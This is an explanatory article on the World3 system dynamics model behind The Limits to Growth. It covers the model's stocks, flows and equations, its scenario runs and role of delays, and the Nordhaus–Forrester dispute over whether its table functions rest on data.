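# World3, the Limits to Growth controversy and its lessons for models of coupled social systems

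## Stock-and-flow models and the origin of World3

World3 is a computer simulation of the world's population, industry, food supply, nonrenewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote it between 1970 and 1972 for the Club of Rome, an informal association of industrialists, scientists and civil servants. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) presented the results to general readers in *The Limits to Growth*. They concluded that if the growth trends of the time continued, population and industrial capacity would probably fall suddenly at some point in the next hundred years. The book has sold 10 million copies, according to the science writer Brian Hayes in *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012). Economists and other scientists have argued since it was published over whether the model supports the conclusion.

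World3 is a system dynamics model, built with a method the MIT engineer Jay Forrester developed from the 1950s onward. The modeller describes a company, a city or the whole world as a set of quantities that fill and drain, writes down what determines how fast each one does so, and uses a computer to calculate how they all change together.

### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

A stock is a quantity that accumulates over time, such as people, machines or pollution. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains: births and deaths for a population, investment and depreciation for machines. Hayes compares the diagram of such a model to the plan of an oil refinery, with vats for the stocks and valves for the flows. One line of bookkeeping updates every stock:

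$$\text{stock}_{\text{new}} = \text{stock}_{\text{old}} + \Delta t \times (\text{inflow} - \text{outflow})$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the time step.

Take an imaginary island of 10,000 people, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. In each decade births add 50 percent to the population and deaths remove 20 percent. After one decade the island has 10,000 + 5,000 − 2,000 = 13,000 people, and after two it has 16,900. Two feedback loops are at work, a feedback loop being a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. More people have more children, which makes for still more people: this loop is reinforcing, because it amplifies a change. More people also means more deaths, which leaves fewer people: this one is balancing, because it opposes the change. (The 1972 book has "positive" and "negative" for the same two things.)

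As long as the rates stay constant and births exceed deaths, the population grows exponentially, by a fixed percentage in each period. Meadows and colleagues estimate the doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. World population in 1970 was 3.6 billion and growing at 2.1 percent a year, so it was on course to double in 33 years. Industrial output was growing at 7 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of ten years. Its growth comes from another reinforcing loop, in which factories produce machines for more factories as well as other goods.

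Now suppose the island's farmland can feed only 20,000 people. The death rate should rise with crowding, but nobody has a formula for how fast. A system dynamics modeller instead marks a few points on a graph and joins them with straight lines to make what is called a table function. Let crowding be the number of people divided by the number the land can feed, and let the death rate per decade be 20 percent at a crowding of 0.5, 50 percent at 1.0 and 100 percent at 1.5. With 13,000 people, crowding is 0.65, and the line between the first two points gives a death rate of 29 percent.

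The population's path then depends on delay, the time between a change and its effect or its perception. If deaths respond to crowding at once, the population grows ever more slowly towards 20,000 and stays there. If stored food instead carries people through the first ten years of a shortage, the death rate follows the crowding of a decade earlier, and the population passes 20,000 before anything restrains it. A third version keeps that delay and adds damage to the land, with every two people above the limit for a decade ruining enough land to have fed one.

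| Year | Deaths respond at once | Deaths respond ten years late | Late response, and crowding ruins land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 15,700 | 16,900 | 16,900 |
| 40 | 18,900 | 22,400 | 22,400 |
| 60 | 19,800 | 19,300 | 19,000 |
| 80 | 20,000 | 17,900 | 13,500 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 20,400 | 14,700 |

The birth rate and the table function are the same in all three columns, but the curves have different shapes. One levels off, one swings around the limit, and one rises too far and then falls to a lower limit, because by year 100 the land can feed only about 15,700. System dynamicists call the general shape of a curve, regardless of its dates and numbers, a behaviour mode. Meadows and colleagues list the same possibilities for any population in a limited environment, and give deer or goats that overgraze their range as a natural example of the last. The mode is called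 overshoot and collapse when growth passes a sustainable level and a steep fall follows.

### From the Club of Rome to World3

Forrester was an engineer who had worked on automatic control and invented magnetic-core computer memory before he moved to MIT's school of management in 1956. There, Hayes recounts, he explained waves of hiring and layoffs in companies as overshoot caused by managers who reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales or stock. His *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) set out the method for companies, and *Urban Dynamics* (1969) extended it to cities.

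The Club of Rome grew out of a meeting of thirty people from ten countries, which the Italian industrial manager Aurelio Peccei convened in April 1968. Its members saw poverty, pollution, inflation, urban sprawl and other problems as parts of one interacting problem. They planned a "Project on the Predicament of Mankind" to study it as a whole, but had no method for doing so until Forrester offered one at a meeting in Bern on 29 and 30 June 1970. According to the economist Walter Hecox in *Limits to Growth Revisited* (1976), Forrester had a first world model ready early in July, and on 20 July the Club began ten days of studying and discussing it at MIT. The Club's executive committee then set up a one-year research programme at MIT with $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation.

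Forrester stayed outside the programme. He expanded his sketch into World2, a model with five stocks (population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution), and published it in *World Dynamics* in 1971. Dennis Meadows, his colleague and former student, led the Club's project. His team of seventeen built World3 by splitting World2 into more detailed sectors.

Hecox considers World2 and World3 exactly the same in essential structure and conclusions. Their reception, however, differed. World2 drew criticism in scientific journals but hardly any public notice. Potomac Associates, the publisher of *The Limits to Growth*, promoted the book by hiring a public relations firm and arranging a symposium for 250 guests at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 2 March 1972.

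The equations took longer to appear. Meadows and colleagues had said that one advantage of a formal model is that anyone can inspect and criticise its assumptions, but the popular book left most of those assumptions to a technical report. That report, the 637-page *Dynamics of growth in a finite world* (1974), had been promised "shortly" and, if that word is taken literally, came out more than two and a half years late. Hecox notes that only a few groups of critics had drafts in the meantime.

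When Hayes later translated the program line by line into another computer language, he counted about 150 equations. Only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. These follow strict bookkeeping rules. For example, a population can change only through births and deaths, since there is no migration from the world as a whole. The rest are auxiliary equations, which carry information from one part of the model to another and can take almost any mathematical form. They include the table functions and contain most of the model's complexity. Hayes also found more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, all of which had to come from real-world knowledge or somebody's estimate.

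The versions, in order:

- World1 (July 1970) was Forrester's first sketch for the Club of Rome.
- World2 (1971) is the model of *World Dynamics*.
- World3 (1972) is the model of *The Limits to Growth*, with its equations in the 1974 volume.
- A revised World3 accompanied *Beyond the Limits* (1992).
- World3-03 is the version for *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004).

Hayes describes the changes to the model in the two later books as subtle. The tone of the books changed more. In 1972 the team believed the world was still within its limits, but Meadows, Randers and Meadows wrote in *A Synopsis*, their summary of the 2004 book, that humanity was already in overshoot.

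### What the 1972 book claimed

Meadows and colleagues stated three conclusions. First, if growth in population, industrialisation, pollution, food production and resource depletion continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, and the most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". Second, people could alter these trends and establish a stable condition that met everyone's basic material needs. Third, the sooner people began working towards this, the better their chances of success would be.

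They called the stable condition global equilibrium. Population and capital would stay constant, with births, deaths, investment and depreciation as low as possible. As Hecox points out, they considered this compatible with continued progress in activities that use few irreplaceable resources and do little environmental damage, but they did not work out how a society would reach it.

The evidence for the first conclusion was a set of computer runs. In the baseline scenario, called the standard run, growth ends because resources run down. In the double-resources run, which starts with twice the resources, pollution ends growth instead. Both runs show overshoot and collapse. From such results, Meadows and colleagues concluded more generally that the structure of the feedback loops matters far more than the exact numbers in them, a claim central to much of the later argument. They wrote that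 even rather large changes in the input data may shift the time of a collapse but do not generally remove it.

*The Limits to Growth* stated that its graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year, and it omitted the vertical scales and kept the time axis vague to emphasize this. It compared its aim to predicting that a ball thrown straight up will slow down, stop and fall. Predicting how high the ball will go or where it will land takes precise information about the ball, the wind and the throw, and the modelers did not have the equivalent for the world. The model also left out nations, trade balances, migration and political processes. It had a single average population, a single class of long-lived pollutants and a single resource that stood for all nonrenewable ones.

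World3 also left out wars and epidemics. Meadows and colleagues thought that this omission, and their choice of the more optimistic estimate in doubtful cases, made growth last longer in the model than it would in reality. They assumed the best possible social conditions to find out how much growth the physical world could then support.

These disclaimers cover only dates and quantities. The book still presents the shape of the curve as a finding about the world, and Meadows and colleagues attached a deadline to part of it, with a confident conditional forecast that the growth of both population and industry "will certainly stop" within a hundred years at most if society carries on much as it is.

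### The questions in dispute

Many of the relations in World3 rested on little evidence. By their own account, Meadows and colleagues had only meagre global data on how pollution affects life expectancy. They drew several plausible curves, tried each in the model and found that the choice did not substantially alter the behaviour mode. They settled on what they considered a conservative guess, in which pollution at ten times the then-current level has almost no effect on lifetimes and pollution at a hundred times that level has a great effect. They argued that leaving the effect out would have been a worse error than guessing its size. That is reasonable, but their test shows only that the choice of curve makes little difference when the rest of the model is as they built it, and the rest contains other guesses.

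A model can also leave out a relation entirely. Meadows, Randers and Meadows acknowledge that the most common criticisms of World3 have been that it underrates technology and the capacity of markets to adapt. They reply that the model already includes both in many ways, and that both have costs. Other critics have objected to the model's use of world averages, which hide the differences between rich and poor.

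If a model's structure matters more than its numbers, rough estimates are good enough. Hayes observes that the inputs are hugely uncertain and that the team supplied no statistical analysis of them. The island model shows why such an analysis might be useful. In its third version, every two people above the limit ruined enough land for one, and the population fell and then recovered. If each person above the limit ruins that much land and nothing else changes, the farmland is gone by year 80 and the population halves every decade after that. Doubling a coefficient is not a small change, and a toy model with one stock of people and one of land proves nothing about World3. But the result does mean that anyone who claims structure matters more than numbers in a particular model needs to test the claim in that model.

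The standard run agrees broadly with history from 1900 to 1970, but the modellers knew that history when they chose their numbers, so the real test starts after 1970. Even after 1970, data from the growth phase are weak evidence, because a world heading for collapse and one that will level off smoothly can look much alike while they are still growing. In the 2004 version of the baseline scenario, the economy turns down a few decades into the twenty-first century and population peaks around 2030, so the observations that could best distinguish the two are either very recent or still to come.

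## How World3 produces growth, overshoot and decline

Industrial capital, the stock of factories and machines, connects the five sectors of World3. Its output goes to farms, hospitals and schools and into new machines, and producing that output uses up resources and releases pollution. Much of the difference between the model's runs therefore depends on whether investment in industrial capital exceeds its depreciation.

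### The five sectors

WorldDynamics, a software project that recoded World3, lists the equations and table functions from the 1974 technical volume. The physical stocks and their flows are as follows.

| Sector | Stock | What fills it | What drains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | People in four age groups (0–14, 15–44, 45–64, 65 and over) | Births, ageing from the group below | Deaths, ageing into the group above |
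| Capital | Industrial capital | Investment | Depreciation |
| Capital | Service capital (schools, hospitals, banks) | Investment | Depreciation |
| Agriculture | Arable land | Development of new land | Erosion, building on farmland |
| Agriculture | Potentially arable land | Nothing | Development |
| Agriculture | Urban and industrial land | Building on farmland | Nothing |
| Agriculture | Land fertility | Regeneration | Damage from pollution |
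| Nonrenewable resources | Resources remaining | Nothing | Use |
| Pollution | Persistent pollution | Emissions, after a delay | Natural absorption |

For births, the model counts half the people aged 15 to 44 as women who can have children:

$$\text{births per year} = \frac{0.5 \times \text{people aged 15–44} \times \text{children per woman}}{\text{years of fertile life}}$$

The number of children per woman lies between a biological maximum and the number that families want, and it moves closer to what families want as birth control improves. Families want fewer children when industrial output per person is high, and more when they expect some of their children to die young.

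Deaths depend on life expectancy. At a life expectancy of 20 years, 5.7 percent of children under 15 die each year, and at 80 years only 0.1 percent do. Life expectancy itself is a product:

$$\text{life expectancy} = \text{normal lifetime} \times m_{\text{food}} \times m_{\text{health}} \times m_{\text{pollution}} \times m_{\text{crowding}}$$

Each $m$ is a multiplier set by the state of another sector. The food multiplier, for example, is 1.0 when people have just enough food to subsist, 1.2 when they have twice as much and zero when they have none. Hayes points out that the modellers chose to multiply these factors rather than add them. Losing one factor completely would only remove its contribution from a sum, but it can make a whole product zero. World3 limits this effect by keeping life expectancy between 20 and 80 years.

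The capital sector produces industrial output and divides it up. Three equations matter most:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\text{capital} \times (1 - F)}{v}$$

$$\text{investment} = s \times \text{output}$$

$$\text{depreciation} = \frac{\text{capital}}{L}$$

Here $F$ is the share of capital needed to obtain resources, $v$ is the capital-output ratio (the units of capital needed to produce one unit of output a year), $s$ is the share of output reinvested in industry and $L$ is the average lifetime of capital in years. The full output equation has one more factor, for capital that stands idle when there are too few workers, but this equals 1 as long as jobs do not outnumber the labour force.

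The reinvested share $s$ is the share of output left after consumption, services and agriculture. Agriculture gets 10 percent of output when food per person matches what people want at their income, and 20 percent when it is half that amount. Services follow the same schedule. A shortage of either food or services therefore leaves less for new machines.

Food production is land area times yield, minus losses. Farmers can raise yields with inputs such as fertiliser, at diminishing returns. The first $40 per hectare triples the yield, but multiplying it by ten takes $1,000 per hectare. Farmers can also develop new land, and the model divides farm investment between the two by comparing what an extra dollar would yield in each. New land gets more expensive as it runs out, from $50 per hectare when all the potential farmland is untouched to $1,500 when half is left and $100,000 for the last of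 it. Intensive farming also wears land out. At five times the natural yield, farmland lasts only 5.5 percent of its normal lifetime.

In World3, resource use is population multiplied by use per person, which follows an S-shaped curve as industrial output per person rises. When industrial output per person doubles from $200 to $400 a year, resource use per person triples. Above $1,200, resource use per person barely rises, because people at that income spend most of any further gain on services.

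Industry pollutes in proportion to the resources it uses, and agriculture in proportion to its inputs. Nature absorbs the pollution, but a smaller fraction of it each year as the stock grows. This puts an implicit ceiling on annual absorption. In the model's table, the half-life of pollution is 11 times its 1970 value when pollution is at 251 times its 1970 level, and 41 times when pollution is at 1,001 times. With straight lines between these points, the amount absorbed per year cannot rise much above 25 times the 1970 amount within the range of the table. If emissions stay above that, pollution keeps accumulating.

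### When industrial capital stops growing

The three capital equations combine into a single formula. Investment minus depreciation gives the change in capital per year, and dividing by capital gives its growth rate $g$:

$$g = \frac{(1-F)\,s}{v} - \frac{1}{L}$$

The formula simplifies by treating $s$ as a constant. The other values come from the documentation for Wolfram's *World3* library, whose author translated the 2004 version into another modelling language, equation by equation, from code that Dennis Meadows sent him. The library's default capital-output ratio is 3 years. Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap* gives the lifetime of industrial capital as 14 years, citing page 221 of the 1974 volume.

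*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) gives a default capital lifetime of 2 years instead. This value cannot produce World3's growth. With $L = 2$, half of all capital would wear out every year, while a capital-output ratio of 3 limits annual investment to a third of the capital stock.

For $s$, the consumption share is 43 percent, as Wolfram records. If agriculture and services take 10 percent each, 37 percent remains. A slightly lower round figure, $s = 0.35$, is a fair illustration for a world in which food and services are close to what people want. With $F = 0.05$, its value while resources are plentiful, the result is:

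$$g = \frac{0.95 \times 0.35}{3} - \frac{1}{14} = 0.111 - 0.071 \approx 3.9\%\text{ a year}$$

Growth stops when the two terms are equal, which happens at $F \approx 0.39$. In World3, $F$ is a table function of the fraction of the original resources still in the ground. The first two columns below come from that table, with the 34 percent row linearly interpolated between two of its points. The growth rates come from the formula, not from a run of the model.

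| Resources remaining | $F$ | Growth of industrial capital per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 0.05 | +3.9% |
| 50% | 0.10 | +3.4% |
| 40% | 0.20 | +2.2% |
| 34% | 0.39 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.50 | −1.3% |
| 20% | 0.70 | −3.6% |
| 10% | 0.90 | −6.0% |

Industry starts to shrink with a third of the resources still in the ground, because mines and wells take up so much of its capital that the rest cannot produce enough new machines to replace the old ones.

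The threshold rises with $s$. At $s = 0.40$, capital can grow until $F$ reaches 0.46. If food falls to half the desired level, $s$ drops to 0.27 and growth stops at $F = 0.21$. Because $g$ is a small difference between two larger numbers, changing $s$, $v$ and $L$ by 10 percent each in the favourable direction raises $g$ from 3.9 to 7.1 percent.

Depletion is only one way to bring $g$ to zero. If $F$ stays at 0.05, capital stops growing when $s$ falls below about 0.23, or when $v$ rises from 3 to about 4.7. In the other three runs, capital stops growing mainly because of changes in $s$ and $v$.

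### The standard run

The standard run assumes no major change in the relationships that governed the world up to 1970. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, and output, food and services per person all grow. In 1970 about 95 percent of the original resources remain, which the 1972 book describes as a 250-year supply at 1970 usage rates.

With growth, that supply lasts a much shorter time than it sounds. Suppose resource use rises by 4 percent a year, a round figure for illustration. Resources then fall to 60 percent of the original amount around 2009, when $F$ first begins to rise, and to 34 percent, where capital stops growing, around 2020. The first 40 percent lasts more than a century and the next 26 percent about eleven years. In the model, growth slows as $F$ rises, so the interval is longer than eleven years, but there is still little time between the first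 sign of scarcity and the end of capital growth.

Industrial output starts to fall before capital does. By the time capital peaks, $F$ has risen from 0.05 to 0.39, and each unit of capital supports about 36 percent less industrial output because a larger share of capital is used to extract resources. Lower output also reduces investment in farms and services. Modern agriculture in the model depends on industrial inputs, so yields fall as those inputs decline.

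The way society divides its output then makes the decline steeper. As food per person drops below what people want, agriculture takes a larger share of output and $s$ shrinks, so capital starts to decline at a lower value of $F$. The reinforcing loop that drove growth now drives decline, because less capital produces less output, which leaves less to invest in capital.

Population keeps growing for some time after industry has peaked. Many young people are still reaching the age at which they have children, and the habits and health care of richer years persist for a while. In the model's tables, lower incomes also eventually lead families to want more children, so births rise again. In the end the lack of food and health services raises the death rate, and population falls.

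This chain has no prices. $F$ acts partly like a price, because scarcer resources tie up more capital, but a rise in $F$ does not prompt anyone to invent a substitute. Critics at the University of Sussex developed this objection at length.

### The double-resources run

In 1972 the team tested its resource estimate by doubling the initial stock and changing nothing else. By the same arithmetic as before, with use growing at 4 percent a year, capital stops growing around 2037 instead of 2020. The delay is only 17 years, roughly one doubling time, because in each doubling time the economy uses about as much as it used in all of history before it. For the 2004 version of the run, Meadows and colleagues report that industry can grow 20 years longer.

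During those years industry grows larger than it ever does in the standard run, and emissions rise with it. They overload natural absorption, so the stock of pollution rises sharply. In World3, pollution increases human deaths by two routes, one much stronger than the other.

The direct route is the multiplier on life expectancy. At ten times the 1970 level of pollution it takes away 1 percent of life expectancy, and at thirty times 5 percent. The other route goes through the soil. Pollution at ten times the 1970 level destroys 10 percent of land fertility each year, and at thirty times 50 percent. Against this, land recovers at a speed that depends on how much farmers spend on maintaining it. If $d$ is the fraction of fertility lost each year and $T$ the recovery time in years, fertility settles at

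$$\frac{\text{fertility}}{\text{natural fertility}} = \frac{1}{1 + dT}$$

In the model's tables, $T$ is 2 years in a very well-fed society, 8 years in one with just enough food to subsist, and 20 years when nobody maintains the land. With pollution at ten times the 1970 level, land fertility therefore settles at 83 percent of normal in the well-fed society and 56 percent in the subsistence society. At thirty times the 1970 level, it settles at 20 percent in the subsistence society.

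Hunger thus leads people to neglect the land, which makes the hunger worse. Pollution starves people long before it poisons many of them directly. This effect through hunger is stronger and is in a different equation, which may also be why the 1972 team got much the same behaviour mode with several different curves for the effect of pollution on lifetimes.

The food shortage also affects industry because this run requires huge investments in agricultural recovery, as the 2004 summary mentions. These investments lower $s$ while $F$ is still fairly low. When food and services per person are both at about 64 percent of what people want, agriculture and services together take 34 percent of output, $s$ drops below 0.23, and capital shrinks even at $F = 0.05$.

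The name "BAU2" refers to slightly different runs. The 1972 run only doubles the stock. The 2004 run also uses better technology to postpone the rise in extraction costs, which keeps $F$ low for longer. Nebel and colleagues describe the scenario as including recycling. When a researcher reports that the world is following BAU2, it helps to check which version the comparison used.

### The comprehensive-technology run

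World3 has no single variable for technology, so the modeller represents it by changing a constant or table in the relevant sector. Many equations contain a switch for this purpose, with one value before a policy year and another after it. In Wolfram's version the policy year is 4000 by default, so the change never happens unless the modeller sets an earlier year.

The 1972 team added technologies one at a time. It first doubled the model's resources and assumed that, from 1975, recycling would cut the need for new resources per unit of output by three quarters. Resource shortages disappeared, but pollution ended growth. Next it also cut pollution per unit of output by three quarters. Population and industry then grew until farmland ran out, and society diverted so much output to agriculture that industry declined.

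The team did not consider these settings realistic. It wrote that cutting pollution by more than three quarters was probably too expensive. At one sugar factory, for example, removing all organic waste from the water would cost 100 times as much as removing 30 percent. The team assumed in these runs that the technologies would work quickly, worldwide and at the chosen strength, to test whether growth could then continue.

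The comprehensive-technology scenario goes furthest in this direction, with much lower pollution, much higher crop yields and resource efficiency above anything in the historical record. Nebel and colleagues report that industry and food production keep growing exponentially while population levels off from the middle of the run. Decline comes only near the end, when some curves fall steeply.

The 2004 version of the model produces different results because it adds a sector in which technology develops in response to problems and requires capital. With pollution control, higher yields and protection against erosion, but no improvement in resource efficiency, the economy declines abruptly after 2070. When the modellers also improve resource efficiency, the decline is gradual. Industrial output starts to fall around 2040, but at the end of the century a stable population of less than eight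 billion still has roughly the same level of welfare as in 2000.

Technology in this version changes the capital-output ratio, $v$. Wolfram's industrial sector receives signals from the pollution and yield technologies, and the pollution signal is named as a multiplier on that ratio. Cleaner factories need more capital for the same output. By the formula, with $F$ at 0.05 and $s$ at 0.35, capital stops growing once technology has raised $v$ by 55 percent.

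Meadows and colleagues take this run as support for their claim that technology alone cannot sustain growth, but that support depends on the cost estimates. If cleaner or more efficient production needed little extra capital, or less than before, $v$ would not rise and this particular decline would not occur.

### The stabilized-world run

In the stabilized-world run, people decide to stop population and industrial growth, and the model represents that decision with further switches. One fixes the desired family size at two children, and another makes birth control completely effective. For industry, the user sets a target for output per person and a year from which it applies.

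From that year, the share of output that people consume depends on how close output per person is to the target. At the target the share is 43 percent, as before. At 20 percent above the target it is 73 percent. If agriculture and services still take 10 percent each, only 7 percent is left for reinvestment, and capital shrinks by almost 5 percent a year. The loop from output to investment to capital, which reinforces growth in every other run, becomes a balancing loop. With a constant population, output per person would settle about 10 percent above the target.

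The runs that include only some of these changes show which of them matter:

- In a 1972 run population stops growing in 1975 and industrial capital in 1985, with no new technology. This prevents the severe collapse, but resource shortages eventually reduce output and the stable state decays.
- In a 2004 run couples limit themselves to two children from 2002. Population peaks at 7.5 billion in 2040. Because there are fewer people to provide for, industry grows faster, until pollution stops it.
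- When the 2004 modellers add a fixed goal for industrial output per person, more than seven billion people live at an adequate standard for almost 30 years, but the soils deteriorate and a long decline begins after 2040.
- When they add technologies for pollution, resources and land as well, nearly eight billion people live at a high level of welfare and the society remains stable to the end of the run.

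The second of these runs is the most surprising, because slower population growth alone does little to reduce pollution. Output that would have gone to feeding and schooling more people goes into machines instead. In this model, births and output must be limited together, and technology must also slow the depletion of resources and soils.

Nonrenewable resources keep falling in the stabilized run too, since nothing refills the stock. If population and goods per person are both twice their 1970 levels, but technology has cut the resources needed per unit to a quarter, total use is the same as in 1970. A supply that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate then still lasts 250 years. "Stable" here means stable until the simulation ends in 2100, with time left after that to find other materials.

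### How delays turn a limit into an overshoot

The 2004 summary names three causes of overshoot: rapid growth, a limit, and a delay or mistake in responding to that limit. World3 contains many delays. Of the 29 stock-like equations in the WorldDynamics listing, 12 describe physical stocks and the other 17 smooth or delay signals between parts of the model.

Nebel and colleagues list default delays of 20 years for pollution to take effect, for health services to change mortality, for people to notice a change in life expectancy and for family size to adjust to income. A food shortage takes two years to register.

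Most of the 20-year delays are chains of three small stocks, each slowly filling the next, so a change in the input has almost no effect at first but continues to have effects long afterwards. If emissions suddenly rise to a new level, about 19 percent of the increase has passed through the delay after 10 years, 58 percent after 20 and 94 percent after 40.

A delay like this does little harm when nothing is growing. If emissions are constant, the pollution arriving each year eventually equals the amount leaving the factories. If emissions grow by 1 percent a year, the amount arriving is 82 percent of the amount leaving. At 3.9 percent growth, the rate in the formula above, it is about half.

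If people freeze emissions on the day the arriving pollution reaches the most they can tolerate, the arriving flow still doubles over the following decades, because the pollution that will cause the increase is already on its way. The flow therefore reaches twice the limit even though society ignored no evidence. Slower growth or a shorter delay would reduce the excess, and with no delay there would be none.

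As in the third version of the island model, exceeding the limit also lowers it, because polluted and neglected land feeds fewer people while the population is still too large.

The standard run fits this account less well. $F$ depends on the resources remaining at that moment, with no delay. The shape of the table postpones the response by keeping $F$ at 0.05 until 40 percent of the resources are gone. Even if the table rose from the beginning, industry would still decline, because the resource stock can only shrink and must push $F$ past the threshold if the economy keeps drawing on it. Delays explain why population continues to grow after industry starts to decline and how far it then has to fall. Industry declines because the model assumes that the economy needs a finite resource and cannot replace it.

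The timing of policies also affects the outcome. The last scenario in the 2004 update introduces the full set of limits and technologies in 1982 instead of 2002. Population then levels off at just above six billion instead of nearly eight billion, pollution peaks 20 years sooner and at a much lower level, and each person ends up with more food, goods and services.

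## Assumed relations and missing data in the dispute between Nordhaus and Forrester

Every run of World3 depends on table functions, graphs whose points somebody had to choose. William Nordhaus, then an associate professor of economics at Yale, argued in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (*Economic Journal*, 1973) that Forrester had made such choices without empirical data. He addressed World2 rather than World3, whose equations were not yet generally available. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *Policy Sciences* with "The debate on World dynamics".

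### What Nordhaus objected to

Nordhaus counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relations in World2 and wrote that "Not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies." Ugo Bardi, a physical chemist who defends the world models, quotes this in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), an article for the website Resilience. In an interview with Oltmans in *On Growth* (1974), a collection of conversations about *The Limits to Growth*, Nordhaus said that the model might as well describe an ant colony or life on Mars until someone tested its assumptions.

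He also had more specific complaints:

- World2 assumes that population grows faster as people become richer, although almost every empirical study had found the opposite.
- Its production equations give absurd results when capital and resources increase together.
- It has no technological progress, so the same inputs always yield the same output.
- Forrester ran the model 130 years ahead, although long-run economic forecasts had generally done badly.

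Nordhaus complained about the absence of prices as well, an objection that the Sussex group later took further.

Forrester told Oltmans that every point in Nordhaus's review, which was then circulating privately, rested on a gross error or a misreading. He said Nordhaus had mistaken a function for its derivative, read a variable in the wrong units, attributed variables to the book that were not in it and misused real-world data. He claimed that the data supported World2 once these errors were corrected. Bardi suspects that the *Economic Journal* refused to print the reply, which would explain why it appeared in a journal few economists read, but he has no record of a refusal.

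### How World2 calculates population growth

The argument about population is the easiest to check, because the equations are short. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Model 8*, a teaching unit on World2, lists all of them with their table functions. If $P$ is the population, then

$$\text{births per year} = 0.04 \times P \times b_{\text{material}} \times b_{\text{food}} \times b_{\text{crowding}} \times b_{\text{pollution}}$$

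$$\text{deaths per year} = 0.028 \times P \times d_{\text{material}} \times d_{\text{food}} \times d_{\text{crowding}} \times d_{\text{pollution}}$$

Each $b$ and $d$ is a multiplier from its own table function. A value of 1 for any of the four conditions (material standard of living, food per person, crowding and pollution) represents roughly its 1970 level.

In World2, births fall as affluence rises, but deaths fall further. When the material standard of living triples, $b_{\text{material}}$ drops from 1 to 0.75 and $d_{\text{material}}$ from 1 to 0.53, so the gap between births and deaths widens. Nordhaus plotted this response with food, crowding and pollution held constant, and compared it with data on birth rates and national income from several countries. He concluded that Forrester had the relation backwards.

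Forrester and colleagues answered that Nordhaus had compared one dimension of the model with data in which everything else was changing too. The following calculation shows how much this matters. It applies the World2 tables to illustrative cases that do not come from a run of the model. All rates are percentages of the population per year.

| Case | Births | Deaths | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions at 1 | 4.03 | 2.68 | +1.35 |
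| Material standard triples, nothing else changes | 3.02 | 1.42 | +1.60 |
| Food also responds to the extra capital | 4.32 | 0.73 | +3.59 |
| Crowding also doubles | 2.77 | 1.65 | +1.12 |
| Pollution also rises tenfold | 2.23 | 2.62 | −0.39 |

The second row shows Nordhaus's reading, in which richer people multiply faster. In the third row the extra capital also reaches farms, as it would in World2 if agriculture kept its normal share, and food per person rises to 1.7. Births go up, deaths halve again and the population grows by 3.6 percent a year. The fourth and fifth rows add crowding and pollution, side effects of growth that act directly on births and deaths and also cut food per person, to 1.03 and then to 0.92. In the last row the population is shrinking, although it is three times as rich as at the start.

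So the same tables can make growth rise or fall with income, depending on what else changes. Forrester was right to reject the comparison, because a curve for one of the four conditions does not predict what a historian would observe. His team ran the complete model, which produced a relation between birth rates and national income similar in shape to the historical one. According to Bardi, Myrtveit re-examined the question in 2005 and agreed with Forrester.

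The reply is weaker as a defence of the assumption itself. In World2 a rich population stops growing because it is crowded, polluted and short of food. Nordhaus thought that affluence itself slows population growth. Both accounts fit a period in which income, crowding and pollution increase together, so data from such a period cannot show which is right. They differ about a society that becomes rich but stays clean and uncrowded. In World2 its population grows at the rate in the third row, doubling in about 20 years. Nordhaus pointed out that the United States, a rich country with plenty of land, was approaching a stable population.

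This problem is familiar in econometrics, which estimates economic relations statistically from observed data. An econometrician would look for cases where income varied and the other conditions did not. Forrester and colleagues could show that Nordhaus had not refuted their population tables, but they could not confirm eight separate tables from a resemblance in one overall curve.

Nordhaus also overstated how much depended on this assumption. He told Oltmans that changing it alone made the results "absolutely different", and that a stable population would relieve all the growing pains in the model. He had tested this on a simplified version of World2. The Cultural Evolution Society describes a similar experiment on the full model, in which the normal birth rate is half of Forrester's value from the start. Population stays much lower and the quality of life rises sharply at first. Then pollution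 rises sharply too, and population and everything else decline. This experiment halves the birth rate rather than making it fall with income, but it shows that lower fertility is not enough to prevent a collapse in World2.

### What the check against history leaves untested

"Without data" was an exaggeration, since World2 included real figures. It starts in 1900 with 1.65 billion people, and its normal density of 26.5 people per square kilometre, multiplied by 135 million square kilometres of land, gives almost exactly the world population of 1970. Bardi adds that the Sussex critics, who examined the models' data in detail, found some of it insufficient but never claimed there was none.

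The constants are the least controversial part of the model. Pollution in World2 has no physical unit. Each person in 1970 produces one "pollution unit" a year, and the standard level is 3.6 billion units, one for each person alive. Nobody could have estimated the death rate at 20 times that level from statistics, because no statistics recorded the variable and pollution had never been that high. The model's table nevertheless sets the death rate at twice normal for that level and 9.2 times normal for 60 times the standard level.

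Forrester's team tested the relations, including the intuitive ones. Hecox explains that they ran the model from 1900 to 1970 to make sure it followed historical patterns. But pollution in World2 starts at about 6 percent of the standard level in 1900 and is near the standard in 1970, and in that range the multiplier on deaths rises only from 0.92 to 0.96. The table's next point is at ten times the standard, and replacing the lines beyond that point with any other curve would not change the run up to 1970.

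A table function makes it easy to miss which part of a relation rests on experience and which on a guess, because both appear as one continuous line and the computer treats them the same way. The model is using the guessed part when it collapses.

Forrester had a general defence of relying on judgement. He told Oltmans that the most important input to a model is descriptive information about how people respond to the pressures on them, and that most observations of this kind are correct. He wanted a computer because people cannot work out in their heads how all the responses interact. In *World Dynamics* he argued that everyone already uses models of society, since a person carries only selected ideas about a city or a country in his head.

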